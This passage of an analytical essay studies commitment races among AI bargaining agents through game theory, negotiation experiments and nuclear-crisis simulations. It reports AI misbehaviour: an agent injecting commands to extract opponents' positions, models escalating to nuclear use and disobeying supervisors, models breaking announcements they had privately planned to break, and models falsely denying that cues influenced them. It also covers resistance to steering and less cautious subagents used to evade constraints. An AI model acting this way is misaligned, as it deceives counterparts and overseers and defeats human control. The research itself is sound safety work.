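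When only Alice feels this penalty and both agents know it, equilibrium analysis gives the strange result that her reluctance seems to help her, but this result deserves little weight. In the equilibrium where both sometimes commit and neither can gain by changing its behaviour, Alice still commits 30% of the time and Bob commits 10%. She averages 0.53 and he averages 0.41. This requires Bob to become less aggressive on learning that Alice is more reluctant, yet if he expects her to commit even slightly less than 30% of the time, he does best to commit every time.

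### Publishing an AI's dispositions

Developers have a reason to keep quiet about how cautious their systems are, because a cautious agent loses a lot if its rivals know it is cautious and nothing if they don't. But this is hard to keep secret, because Bob commits only 30% of the time when he is exactly indifferent between committing and waiting, and a slight suspicion that Alice never commits is enough to make him commit. Her record would soon strengthen the suspicion, since an agent that commits 30% of the time would wait ten times in a row in only about 3% of cases. A widely used model bargains far more than ten times, and its rivals may be able to rent a copy and test it.

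An agent that hides its caution may also find it harder to use safer kinds of commitment, such as renegotiation clauses and surrogate goals. These work only if the other side can verify them, and an agent that lets the other side inspect it may reveal its caution.

A developer could instead publish a fuller description of its agent. Knowing that Alice is slow to commit doesn't tell Bob whether she will accept 0.2. If he also knows that she refuses such offers slightly more than 23% of the time, as Yudkowsky's policy requires, he gains nothing by committing. He may as well wait, and each then gets 0.5. This works only if Alice does refuse that often after Bob has committed, when refusing leaves her 0.7 worse off. She therefore needs a firm disposition to refuse. Her developers can choose it slowly, before she meets any rival, but a bias against every binding act would rule it out.

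### Agreements between developers

Several developers could adopt caution together. Suppose a share *c* of all agents always waits, agents meet at random, and no agent can tell which kind it is facing. The remaining agents learn how often agents overall commit, and adjust. As more agents become cautious, the others find committing safer and do it more often. The overall rate of commitment therefore stays at 30% until the others are committing every time.

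| Share of cautious agents | The others commit | Encounters that end in a fight | Cautious agents get | The others get |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 30% of the time | 9% | – | 0.41 |
| 50% | 60% | 9% | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| 70% | always | 9% | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| 80% | always | 4% | 0.44 | 0.54 |
| 90% | always | 1% | 0.47 | 0.67 |

An agreement that covered half of all agents would thus leave the number of fights unchanged, because the agents outside it would commit more often and offset the members' caution. If the agreement covers more than 70% of agents, it prevents fights and everyone is better off. But agents outside it do better still, so members are increasingly tempted to leave. The exact threshold depends on the invented payoffs of the pie game, and a smaller agreement would do some good if outside agents adjusted less fully.

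Members would do better if they could recognise each other. Each could then wait when it meets another member and bargain as usual with everyone else. It would get 0.5 from members and 0.41 from outsiders, so an agent would never lose by joining or gain by staying out. The parliaments in the desert dispute used the same approach when each changed its instructions only if the other did.

Such an agreement works only if members can reliably prove that they are cautious and that their developers haven't added exceptions for valuable deals. Checking another agent's membership also means looking at it before bargaining, which could be penalised, just as Alice had a reason to penalise Bob for looking at her program. That risk is probably smaller here, because a certificate of caution doesn't reveal what either side will demand.

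### A small chance of facing a stubborn bargainer

In the pie game, an agent either commits or doesn't, but in a longer negotiation Bob often can't tell whether Alice is bound to her demand or merely holding out. *Bargaining and Reputation* (Abreu and Gul, 2000) analyzes the effects of this uncertainty. In its model, two players divide a pie that loses value over time. Each player has a small probability *z* of being obstinate, meaning it always demands the same share and never accepts less. Otherwise, the player is rational and can change its demand at any time.

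A rational player that softens its demand reveals that it isn't obstinate. Its opponent, which might still be obstinate, then has no reason to give way, so softening amounts to conceding. Rational players therefore imitate obstinate ones, each holding out and hoping the other will give in first.

The length of the wait follows from what each side gains by holding out. Suppose Alice demands *a* and Bob demands *b*, and the pie loses a fraction *r* of its value each day. By not conceding today, Alice loses *r*(1 − *b*), the interest on the share Bob would leave her. If Bob gives in, she gains *a* + *b* − 1 compared with conceding. She is willing either to wait or to concede only if Bob's daily chance of giving in is

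*r*(1 − *b*)/(*a* + *b* − 1).

If both players demand 0.8 of the pie and it loses 1% of its value a day, each has a 0.33% chance of giving in each day. Half of these negotiations last more than 104 days. A rational player averages 0.2, the same as it would have got by conceding at once, and delay destroys about 60% of the pie. If each player has a 1% chance of being obstinate, only one pair in 10,000 consists of two obstinate players, who never agree. The rest of the waste comes from pairs in which at least one player could have settled on the first day.

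The outcome changes if one side asks for less. Suppose Alice demands 0.7 and Bob 0.8. By the formula, a rational Alice gives in faster than a rational Bob, so each day she holds out is stronger evidence that she is obstinate. Her reputation for obstinacy would therefore grow faster than Bob's, and in equilibrium he concedes immediately with a probability of 78% if *z* is 1%, and 99% if *z* is one in a million. Abreu and Gul prove that as obstinacy becomes rare, delay disappears in all but exceptional cases. One exception is the perfectly symmetrical case in which both demand 0.8. In *Reputational Bargaining*, a survey of this literature, Fanning and Wolitzky (2020) point out that rational players therefore have a reason to make moderate demands.

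An agent known not to be obstinate does very badly in this model. If Bob might be obstinate and Alice is known not to be, Bob gets the largest share that any obstinate player in his position would demand. Levin's 2006 lecture notes, also titled *Bargaining and Reputation*, contrast this with the two-sided case. If only one patient player can build a reputation, the other side's doubt about that player largely determines the outcome, whereas if both can, neither wants to admit to being flexible. A published guarantee that Alice will never bind herself to anything would remove Bob's doubt about whether she is obstinate, and with it her protection.

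Merely being less likely to bind herself costs her much less. In a variant by the economist Kambe, which Fanning and Wolitzky describe, both players start out flexible. Each becomes stuck with its own demand with a known probability, and the other can't see whether this has happened. This is closer to what developers would change if they made an AI more cautious. In the main equilibrium, the players make demands that add up to exactly the whole pie and agree at once. If they are equally patient, Alice's share is

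ln *z*<sub>B</sub>/(ln *z*<sub>A</sub> + ln *z*<sub>B</sub>),

where *z*<sub>A</sub> and *z*<sub>B</sub> are the chances that Alice and Bob get stuck. The table keeps Bob's chance at 1%.

| Alice's chance of getting stuck | Alice's share |
|---|---|
| 1% | 50% |
| 0.1% | 40% |
| 0.01% | 33% |
| One in a million | 25% |

In this model, Alice loses a tenth of the pie by becoming ten times less likely to get stuck, and a quarter by becoming 10,000 times less likely. Her share falls towards nothing only as her chance of getting stuck approaches zero. She can therefore be very reluctant to commit and still keep a substantial share, unless her reluctance is perfect.

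People behave somewhat as the theory predicts. In *Bargaining and reputation*, Embrey, Fréchette and Lehrer (2015) tested Abreu and Gul's model in a laboratory experiment that included obstinate types. Their subjects imitated those types, though some opened with accommodating demands instead.

Disagreement is less dangerous in these models than in a commitment race. Delay shrinks the pie gradually, whereas a clash in the pie game leaves both sides worse off than if they had never bargained. A flexible player can also give in at any time, so it never discovers too late that both sides are locked in. The models still give reason to think that a few rash systems could affect everyone else, because flexible agents would have an incentive to imitate them.

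### What negotiating language models have shown

Experiments with language models offer some evidence on whether soft bargainers do badly. In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026) had five models haggle over second-hand and retail goods. Each buyer had a secret maximum price and each seller a secret minimum. Every model played both roles against every model, including itself, over the same 600 items, making 15,000 negotiations of up to ten rounds each. For 400 of the items, some price would have suited both sides.

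Bergemann and colleagues describe the buyer Gemini-2.5-Flash as cautious and high-concession. Where a deal was possible, it did worst of the five buyers on both main measures. The table compares it with the most successful model, OpenAI's o3.

| | Gemini-2.5-Flash | o3 |
|---|---|---|
| As buyer: share of the gains when a deal closed | 24.3% | 47.2% |
| As buyer: negotiations that ended in a deal | 86.4% | 98.0% |
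| As buyer: remaining room given up per round | 67% | 47% |
| As seller: share of the gains when a deal closed | 57.6% | 77.0% |
| As seller: negotiations that ended in a deal | 94.9% | 95.6% |

The buyer's low deal rate is surprising, since one might expect an accommodating agent at least to reach agreement more often. But the same model was about average as a seller. o3 opened at about three times its minimum price as a seller but then conceded faster than any other seller, so it wasn't simply stubborn. Gemini-2.5-Pro conceded slowly as a seller and captured 72.6% of the gains, but it had the lowest deal rate of any seller, 91.7%.

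The models differ in many ways, so comparing them doesn't show that conceding caused the poor results. All five date from 2025, and newer models may bargain differently.

The other large experiment, reported in *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025), varied the agents' instructions but ran every agent on the same model, GPT-4o-mini. The 253 participants wrote the instructions, and the agents then met in a round robin of about 120,000 negotiations over a chair sale, a tenancy and a job offer. Another model scored each set of instructions from 0 to 100 for warmth, meaning friendliness and empathy, and for dominance, meaning assertiveness and competitiveness.

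Warmer agents reached agreement more often. By the study's regression estimates, an agent that scored 50 points higher for warmth had about 50% higher odds of a deal in the chair sale and about 40% higher odds in the tenancy and job negotiations. In those two negotiations, where the sides could trade one issue against another, it earned about 30 points less per deal, out of roughly 1,800, but about 130 points more when failed negotiations were counted. An agent that scored 50 points higher for dominance earned about 20 points more per deal but had no clear advantage overall. In the chair sale, neither trait had a clear effect on the amount an agent claimed.

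Softer agents made fewer deals in one experiment and more in the other. This may be partly because an agent can be warm without making concessions. One entrant in the competition told its agent to behave like a therapist and build rapport, and scored 95 for warmth and 85 for dominance.

Among the entries, the agent that claimed the most value slipped commands into its messages that made opponents reveal their bargaining positions, then pressed them on what they had revealed. The best all-round agent analysed its goals, limits and opponent at length before bargaining, and had safeguards to keep this analysis private. It reached agreement in 81% of its negotiations and ranked in the 93rd percentile for value claimed. These are only two entries, and both had many other features, but they fit the view that an agent loses more when opponents can learn how it will bargain than when it takes time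 to think.

Both experiments measure something closer to readiness to concede, not slowness to commit, since an agent could revise its offer until the other side accepted it and had no way to bind itself to a demand. The buyer that Bergemann and colleagues call cautious was quick to commit, finishing its negotiations in fewer rounds than any other buyer. Greater caution about binding acts might even have helped some of the losing agents. When no price could benefit both sides, GPT-4.1 still sold to o3 below its own minimum in 11.5% of negotiations, and it would have refused those sales if it had checked more carefully before accepting.

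In *LLM Rationalis?*, Shah, Agarwal and colleagues compared four language models with human negotiators. They found that people adjusted to the situation, while the models opened near the extremes of the possible range and held to fixed points whatever their bargaining power. If this is common, language models may often look like Abreu and Gul's obstinate players without having bound themselves to anything. That would give a cautious agent some protection, since its rivals couldn't safely assume that it would give in.

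### What a direct test would need

An experiment to measure how much an agent loses through caution itself would have to let agents bind themselves. At any moment, an agent could lock in a demand, which software would then enforce. The other agent would learn of the demand only after a delay, and incompatible demands would leave both sides worse off than if they had failed to trade. Chlaß and Miettinen let human subjects make binding commitments of this kind, but they weren't studying how slow people were to make them.

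The experimenters would then use instructions or training to make randomly chosen agents more reluctant to lock in a demand. They would also have to check that these agents open with the same demands and accept the same offers as the others. Otherwise the experiment would again measure willingness to concede.

The experiment should also vary what the opponent knows. In one condition the opponent would learn that it faces a reluctant agent, and in another it would learn nothing. Agents should meet the same opponents many times, and also meet new ones, so that they have a chance to discover an opponent's caution for themselves. The pie game predicts that the reluctant agent's average stays near 0.41 when its caution is hidden and falls towards 0.2 when it is known. About 380 independent encounters per condition would give an 80% chance of detecting a fall in fights from 9% to 4%. That is far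 fewer than the 15,000 negotiations that Bergemann and colleagues ran.

### When caution is cheap and when it is costly

Alice averages 0.5 − 0.3*b* when she waits, where *b* is the chance that Bob commits, so she loses little by being cautious if her caution does little to raise *b*. Her caution may have little effect on *b* because Bob can't detect it, because he can't bind himself quickly, or because he would lose by committing against an agent that sometimes refuses. If he is more than 30% likely to commit whatever she does, waiting is her better choice.

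How much an agent loses by delaying depends on how fast its rivals can move. If Bob has a 1% chance of locking in his demand each day, Alice loses about 0.02 on average by thinking for a week, compared with an even split. If he has a 1% chance each minute, she loses about 0.14 by thinking for an hour. These figures assume that he doesn't react to the delay. If he knows how long she will take and can act within that time, she loses 0.3.

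Some delay can be useful even to an agent that fears a rival's first move. *Brook No Compromise* models two sides that each prefer a different policy. A side that is willing to compromise stalls to learn whether the other is willing too. If it stalls too long, the other side may move first and force a poor compromise on it, but if it stalls too briefly, it may permanently alienate an opponent who would never have supported its policy.

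An agent known to be cautious loses more when its rival can lock in a more extreme demand. If agents can commit only to a demand of 0.6, an agent known to wait gets 0.4, compared with the 0.49 that each averages when neither is cautious. If they can commit to 0.95, it gets 0.05 instead of 0.30. A single encounter with very high stakes is therefore dangerous for an agent known to be cautious, unless something limits the rival's demands or the agent can credibly refuse them.

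High stakes also strengthen the case for caution, because they make mistakes worse. The figure of 0.41 assumes that ordinary agents judge each other correctly. If misjudgements turned more than about 23% of their encounters into additional fights, Alice would do better as a known waiter, even with only 0.2. If a fight left each side with −5 instead of −0.5, that threshold would fall to about 5%.

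## Whether an AI's reasoning about commitments can be steered

A developer that accepts the drawbacks of caution still has to use training or instructions to change how a model reasons about threats and commitments, and the change has to last in negotiations that matter. Experiments with current models are relevant to both requirements, although few of them let a model make binding commitments.

### How models behave when they can make threats

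The most detailed evidence comes from Project Kahn, a tournament of simulated nuclear crises that Payne (2026) reports in *AI Arms and Influence*. Three language models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, led rival nuclear powers. Each pair of models met six times and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. Both sides moved at the same time, as in the pie game. On each turn, each model announced what it would do and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Sometimes the software replaced a model's choice with a more violent one, and the opponent couldn't tell that this was an accident.

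In every game, at least one side resorted to nuclear alerts or demonstrations. The table shows how often each model reached each level of escalation.

| Share of the model's games | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear alerts or demonstrations | 100% | 100% | 93% |
| Use of tactical nuclear weapons | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Threat of a strategic nuclear strike | 64% | 29% | 36% |
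| All-out nuclear war | 0% | 7% | 14% |

Gemini chose all-out war once. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times because an accident escalated a choice that was already extreme.

The threats usually failed. Payne counted 268 nuclear moves that the opponent had a chance to answer, and the opponent de-escalated after only 25% of them. Eight of the 30 available actions conceded something to the other side, and no model chose any of them, even when it was losing. Kokotajlo describes consequentialists as bullying the weak and giving in to credible threats, but these models bullied their opponents and did not give in. In the pie game, a demand for 0.8 that succeeded a quarter of the time and otherwise led to a fight would average −0.175, so an agent facing opponents like these should stop making such demands. The comparison is loose, because the simulation scored territory and an opponent could de-escalate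 without conceding anything.

The models did what they had announced about 70% of the time. Claude matched its announcements in 84% of its low-level moves, when little was at stake, but at higher levels it usually went further than it had announced. Its announcements were therefore not commitments in Schelling's sense, and Claude had no way in the game to make one. Project Kahn measures readiness to threaten and escalate, which is related to readiness to commit but not the same.

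GPT-5.2's behaviour depended on whether the scenario had a deadline. Without one, it held back and lost all four of its games against the other models. Its opponents exploited this restraint, as Bob does when he knows that Alice always waits. With a deadline, it used tactical nuclear weapons in all eight of its games and won six. Only particular scenarios had deadlines, so Payne can't fully separate the effect of a deadline from that of the rest of the scenario. But the result is worrying for anyone who hopes to rely on a cautious disposition, because a rival about to lock in a demand also creates a deadline.

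When GPT-5.2 played itself, neither side went beyond nuclear posturing in 40 turns. When Claude played itself, the game escalated to the use of nuclear weapons by turn 4 and ended by turn 7. These are single games in different scenarios, but they fit the prediction from the pie game that two restrained agents do well together.

### Other simulations

Research on escalation by language models began before Project Kahn. One of the older test environments is *Welfare Diplomacy*, a variant of the board game Diplomacy in which countries can invest in their people's welfare as well as in conquest. In wargames published in 2024, Rivera and colleagues found that most of the models they tested escalated, often suddenly, and that a few games ended in nuclear use. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes a 2025 study of 12 newer models with similar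 results. In that study, better reasoning did not reduce the danger, and some models disobeyed their supervisors' orders by launching nuclear strikes.

A much larger test suggests more restraint. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, gave eight models 151 scenarios written by experts, varied the country and the wording, and collected about 380,000 answers. In crises, the models recommended a nuclear threat in 8% to 22% of answers, depending on the model, and nuclear use in under 2%.

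GPT-5.2 took part in both studies. If it chose nuclear use in 2% of its decisions, about 20% of eleven-turn games would include at least one such choice. Project Kahn's deadline games averaged eleven turns, and GPT-5.2 used nuclear weapons in every one it played, so the larger number of decisions per game doesn't explain the difference. A model may behave quite differently when it gives one piece of advice than when it is trying to win a crisis that has been getting worse for ten turns.

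Models also answered the same question inconsistently. Jensen and colleagues asked every question five times, and all five answers to a crisis question agreed in only 43% of cases. In 24% of cases, the same model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. If a model recommends a nuclear threat 20% of the time in a given situation, five runs would miss this tendency about a third of the time.

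Models also differ in whether they treat announcements as binding. In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had three models play six repeated games in which each agent wrote a private plan, made a public announcement and then acted. This difference produced a gap in payoffs from the first round onwards. The same model could keep every announcement in one game and break nearly all of them in another. Where models broke their announcements most often, over 90% of the deviations were already in the private plan.

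This complicates any attempt to make a model careful about commitments. A model that regards its announcements as cheap talk may see no reason to be careful about them. If its counterpart takes them as binding and responds with a binding demand of its own, the two can end up in a conflict that the first model did not foresee.

### The plan to test for rash commitments

The Center on Long-Term Risk's April 2026 agenda addresses commitments more directly. Some of its planned tests examine a model's behaviour, for example whether it endorses an irreversible commitment that rules out a safe Pareto improvement, or fails to suggest such an improvement where one is clearly advisable. Others examine its reasoning, checking whether it can recognise a safe Pareto improvement after reading a definition, and whether it refuses to use one because it has misunderstood the other side's incentives.

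The agenda also counts it as a failure if a model says a question is settled when experts still dispute it, or disputed when it is settled, and the model's view affects whether it would use a safe Pareto improvement. For example, a model might say that foreknowledge independence is plainly unnecessary, although the Center is still undecided.

The tests would start with ordinary conversations and become more realistic. Language models would later negotiate through subagents, and then play in environments such as *Welfare Diplomacy* and Project Kahn. The Center had a preliminary example of a failure when it published the plan. It intends to share its data with safety teams at AI companies.

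The Center doesn't expect too much from the results, because clear failures may appear in only a small fraction of high-stakes prompts and present models may be a poor guide to future ones. It has also found current models mostly poor at reasoning about safe Pareto improvements, even when given a lot of explanatory material. The Center describes this as an anecdotal impression, but if it is right, models may need more than such material to reason well about the subject.

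### What developers can change

Developers have several ways to influence how a model handles commitments:

- They can add material to its training data, such as clear explanations of commitment races and safe Pareto improvements.
- They can write a specification of how the model should behave and train it to comply.
- They can put guidance into its context, the text that it reads while it works.
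- They can fine-tune it on examples of careful decisions.
- They can alter its activations, the numbers that it computes internally as it produces text.

Adding material to a model's context is the easiest of these methods, and it can have large effects. In *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (Adl and Williams, 2026), eight models played six parties to the dispute over Greenland in 3,604 games. All eight became more escalatory when the prompt presented American coercion as a real possibility. Prompts that stressed international law and Greenland's right to self-determination brought escalation back to nearly its original level, at least in the English-language games.

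A few sentences can make a model more cautious about committing, but this offers limited reassurance, since a few other sentences had made it less cautious. In a negotiation, the model's context includes the rival's messages as well as the developer's text, so a rival can word its messages to encourage the model to commit rashly or give way.

Nudges can also have the opposite of their intended effect. In *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs*, Blandfort, Karayil and colleagues (2026) gave models choices such as which of two groups of people to save, then added a short cue favouring one option. The cues changed how often models chose an option by 12 to 18 percentage points on average, depending on the set of questions. In the life-saving task, about 18% of the statistically significant effects went against the cue. Where a model already had a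 preference, cues that opposed it backfired 26% of the time, compared with 13% for cues that agreed with it. A cue meant to restrain a model inclined to commit would also oppose its preference.

When models reasoned before answering, appeals to emotion or to the user's wishes influenced them somewhat less, while worked examples influenced them much more. This suggests that showing a reasoning model several examples of careful commitment would work better than telling it that its user wants it to be careful. In 78% of the backfires that Blandfort and colleagues examined, the model identified the cue but wrongly denied that it had made any difference.

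Researchers can also try to steer a model's reasoning by changing its activations instead of persuading it. In *Static Unit-Scale Bias Steering Transfers Poorly to a Reasoning-Distilled LLM*, Liu and Sreedhar looked for an internal direction linked to common reasoning errors, such as ignoring how rare something is. Adding different amounts of this direction to the activations of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct moved its rate of tempting wrong answers between 31% and 69% on the most vulnerable types of question. In a model with the same architecture that had learned to reason at length, the same method moved the error rate by no more than five percentage points, with no steady pattern, although the relevant distinction was still detectable in the model's activations. Liu and Sreedhar claim only that this fixed form of steering can fail to carry over, and leave open whether more flexible forms would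 work.

Some models can recover from steering while it is still being applied. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) steered models towards irrelevant subjects as the models answered questions. In 3.8% of its responses, Llama-3.3-70B stopped, wrote that it had made a mistake and gave a better answer. Four smaller models did this less than 1% of the time. This resistance could protect a model from an attacker, but it might also weaken changes its developers make for safety.

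McKenzie and colleagues also fine-tuned a smaller model on examples of self-correction. It tried to correct itself more often but was no more likely to succeed. Fine-tuning on examples of prudent bargaining might similarly teach a model to say that it should think carefully before committing, without improving its decisions.

None of these experiments on nudges and steering concerned commitments. Blandfort and colleagues studied moral choices and stereotypes, and Liu and Sreedhar studied errors of judgement on questions that have correct answers. Their results show that developers can't assume a change will carry over from one model or situation to another, but not that caution about committing would carry over badly.

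A written specification can influence a model only through its training or its context, so the same doubts apply to it. But other developers can read it, which may help if several of them want to adopt caution together.

### No agreed answers to train on

Training needs a way to tell good responses from bad ones. Jensen and colleagues provide no correct answers to their nuclear scenarios because experts disagree about them, and commitments raise the same problem. In the pie game, whether A should commit depends on how likely B is to commit and on whether B's losses count. Rewarding whatever is best for A trains the model to race, while always rewarding waiting trains it to wait even when the chance of a clash is only 10%, which lowers its own average payoff by 0.2.

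Judging by results doesn't solve this. If B is 40% likely to commit, A gets 0.38 on average by waiting and 0.28 by committing. But committing would still get A the larger share 60% of the time, and a human rater who saw only those cases would approve. Averaging over many encounters would correct this impression, but the most serious commitments are unlikely to happen often.

Developers could instead grade the model's reasoning by checking whether it considered that B might already have committed. This criterion is easier to agree on, but it doesn't specify how the model should weigh that possibility.

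### Tests at low stakes

A model trained to have an aversion of fixed strength to committing could look careful in small tests and still take large risks in a serious negotiation, because the aversion has the least effect when the stakes are high. Developers who had tested the model only on small bargains would overestimate its caution.

GPT-5.2's opponents in Project Kahn made a similar mistake. In one game, after GPT-5.2 had shown restraint for 18 turns, Gemini cited its record of not following through on threats and predicted conventional mobilisation on the next turn. GPT-5.2 instead chose a campaign of nuclear strikes. A developer who had watched those 18 turns might have made the same prediction.

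Rare failures are hard to find even if the tests are realistic. If a model makes a disastrous commitment in one out of every 1,000 high-stakes negotiations, a test of 300 negotiations has only a 26% chance of catching the failure. A developer would need to test about 3,000 negotiations for a 95% chance. The same model would make an average of ten such commitments in its first 10,000 real negotiations.

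These numbers are a reason to prefer tests that search for failures, for instance by adding deadlines and existential threats, over tests that sample ordinary cases. Jensen and colleagues found that adding sentences about a threat to the state's survival and a possible strategic strike raised the share of nuclear recommendations by 4 to 8 points in three of the eight models they tested. The other five showed no significant change, but a model that passes under one kind of pressure may still fail under another.

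### Caution that spreads to useful commitments

A model that has learned to distrust binding commitments may also distrust the ones that make conflict less harmful, some of which work only if an agent adopts them early. It is hard to predict how far this reluctance would spread. Jensen and colleagues found that models which behaved alike in one area often differed in another. Claude was among the least forceful models in a crisis, yet it declined to cooperate with arms-control agreements more often than five of the other seven models. A developer who measured only its behavior in a crisis would have missed this, though the benchmark doesn't show whether the two tendencies have a common cause.

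The arms-control questions also show how good judgement can be scored as unwillingness to cooperate. The models normally had to choose between cooperating and not cooperating. When Jensen and colleagues let models reject both options in a small sample, they did so in 14 of 24 arms-control answers, and all 14 proposed cooperating on conditions. A careful bargainer should often want a conditional commitment like this. A test of caution should therefore let models write their own terms, and should count both rash demands and refusals of a safe fallback as failures.

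### Reasoning past the bias

A selfish agent in the pie game that holds back when the chance of a clash is 20% gives up 0.1 on average. How a capable agent responds to such losses could depend on why it is cautious. An agent that is cautious because it overestimates the danger will become less so when it gets better evidence. An agent that dislikes binding itself has no such reason to change, since it doesn't consider the dislike an error. But it is also more likely to dislike useful commitments.

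Payne suspects that GPT-5.2's restraint came from training on human feedback, and that this training set a high threshold for escalation without forbidding it. Payne can't confirm this from outside the company that made the model. Even under pressure, GPT-5.2 described its nuclear strikes as limited to military targets and never chose all-out war. If this explanation is right, the trained preference still shaped the model's behavior after it no longer kept the model from using nuclear weapons.

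Later training can also reduce a model's caution. In *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026), reinforcement learning that rewarded success in bargaining made language models stronger but less honest negotiators. Training buyer and seller together produced aggressive bargaining that favoured the seller and left the pair with less in total than untrained models achieved. A company that trains its model to be careful and then rewards it for profitable deals might undo the earlier training without noticing.

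An agent that is cautious only about commitments it makes itself can build a subagent that lacks this caution and have the subagent make the demand. To prevent this, developers would have to make the agent treat creating such a subagent as a commitment.

Caution could also be lost gradually and unintentionally, without any generation of a system making a decision that looked like abandoning it. Suppose the felt cost of committing starts at 0.2 and each generation passes on only 90% of it. After ten generations the cost would be about 0.07, and two such agents in the pie game's equilibrium would fight in about 5% of their encounters, up from 1% at the start.

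### Attitudes that don't correct themselves

Experience corrects some mistakes about commitments. If A thinks B is only 20% likely to commit but keeps ending up in fights, it will revise its estimate. The Center on Long-Term Risk, citing work by Cooper and colleagues, warns that experience doesn't correct attitudes to decision theory in the same way.

When an updateless A refuses 0.2 and ends up with −0.5, the loss gives it no reason to think it chose wrongly, because it judges its policy by how good that policy looked at the start. More intelligence may only make A better at following this standard. When A helps design a successor, it will judge the candidates by the same standard.

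Early attitudes could therefore have lasting effects even if nobody deliberately locks them in. This is a reason to pay attention to them soon, but it also makes intervention risky, because developers who instil the wrong attitude can't count on the model to discover their mistake. Teaching a model which questions remain open seems safer than teaching it an answer. But the model will still have to act on some view when it meets a rival, and its developers will have influenced that view even if they didn't mean to.

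### Correcting only clear mistakes

The Center responds to many of these difficulties by targeting narrow failures of reasoning and leaving a model's general bargaining style alone. A developer might correct a model that overlooks the possibility that both sides could commit at once, or one that wrongly treats a renegotiation clause as an obligation to lower its demand. The developer can recognise these errors without a complete theory of bargaining because the questions involved have right answers. Correcting them should not make a model reluctant to use good commitments. A capable agent also has reason to keep a correction that helps it achieve its goals, but may have reason to remove a bias that hinders it.

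The pie game gives this approach mixed support. The two agents that always fight do so because each underestimates the other's readiness to commit. Accurate beliefs and equilibrium play would cut their fights to 9% of encounters. Narrow corrections can't reduce fights to the 1% achieved with a felt cost of 0.2, because the remaining fights don't come from errors.

Better reasoning can even cause fights. Suppose each agent wrongly believes the other has a 40% chance of committing. Both wait, and each gets a payoff of 0.5. Correcting their beliefs may move them to the equilibrium where each gets only 0.41. An accurate selfish agent can therefore be worse for others than a mistaken but timid one. Narrow corrections are safest when they reveal an option that benefits both sides, such as a fallback that doesn't raise either side's demands.

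Graders will sometimes find it hard to tell a clear mistake from a difference of opinion. Whether a model had "clear reason" to look for alternatives, or whether a safe Pareto improvement was plainly advisable, may depend on questions that the Center lists as unsolved. Grading only the obvious cases would avoid disputes but leave out many of the situations where a good bargainer is most needed.

A model may also make a mistake that its own reasoning has identified. In one Project Kahn game, Claude wrote that it "may be under-weighing the risks of continued escalation", and on the same turn threatened a strategic nuclear strike. Gemini wrote that GPT-5.2's empty threats might conceal preparations for a real attack, then predicted that no attack would come. Because both models mentioned the relevant risk, a test that graded only their reasoning might have passed them.

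Researchers could compare narrow and broad changes by using ordinary conversations to teach one group of models to avoid specific errors about commitments, and training another group to be reluctant to bind themselves at all. Both groups would then negotiate, with and without a deadline, through subagents that can lock in demands. Their rivals would try to talk them into committing. The researchers would count rash demands, rejected fallbacks and subagents less cautious than the models that built them. They could then train both groups further to make profitable deals and repeat the comparison to see which kind of change lasts longer.
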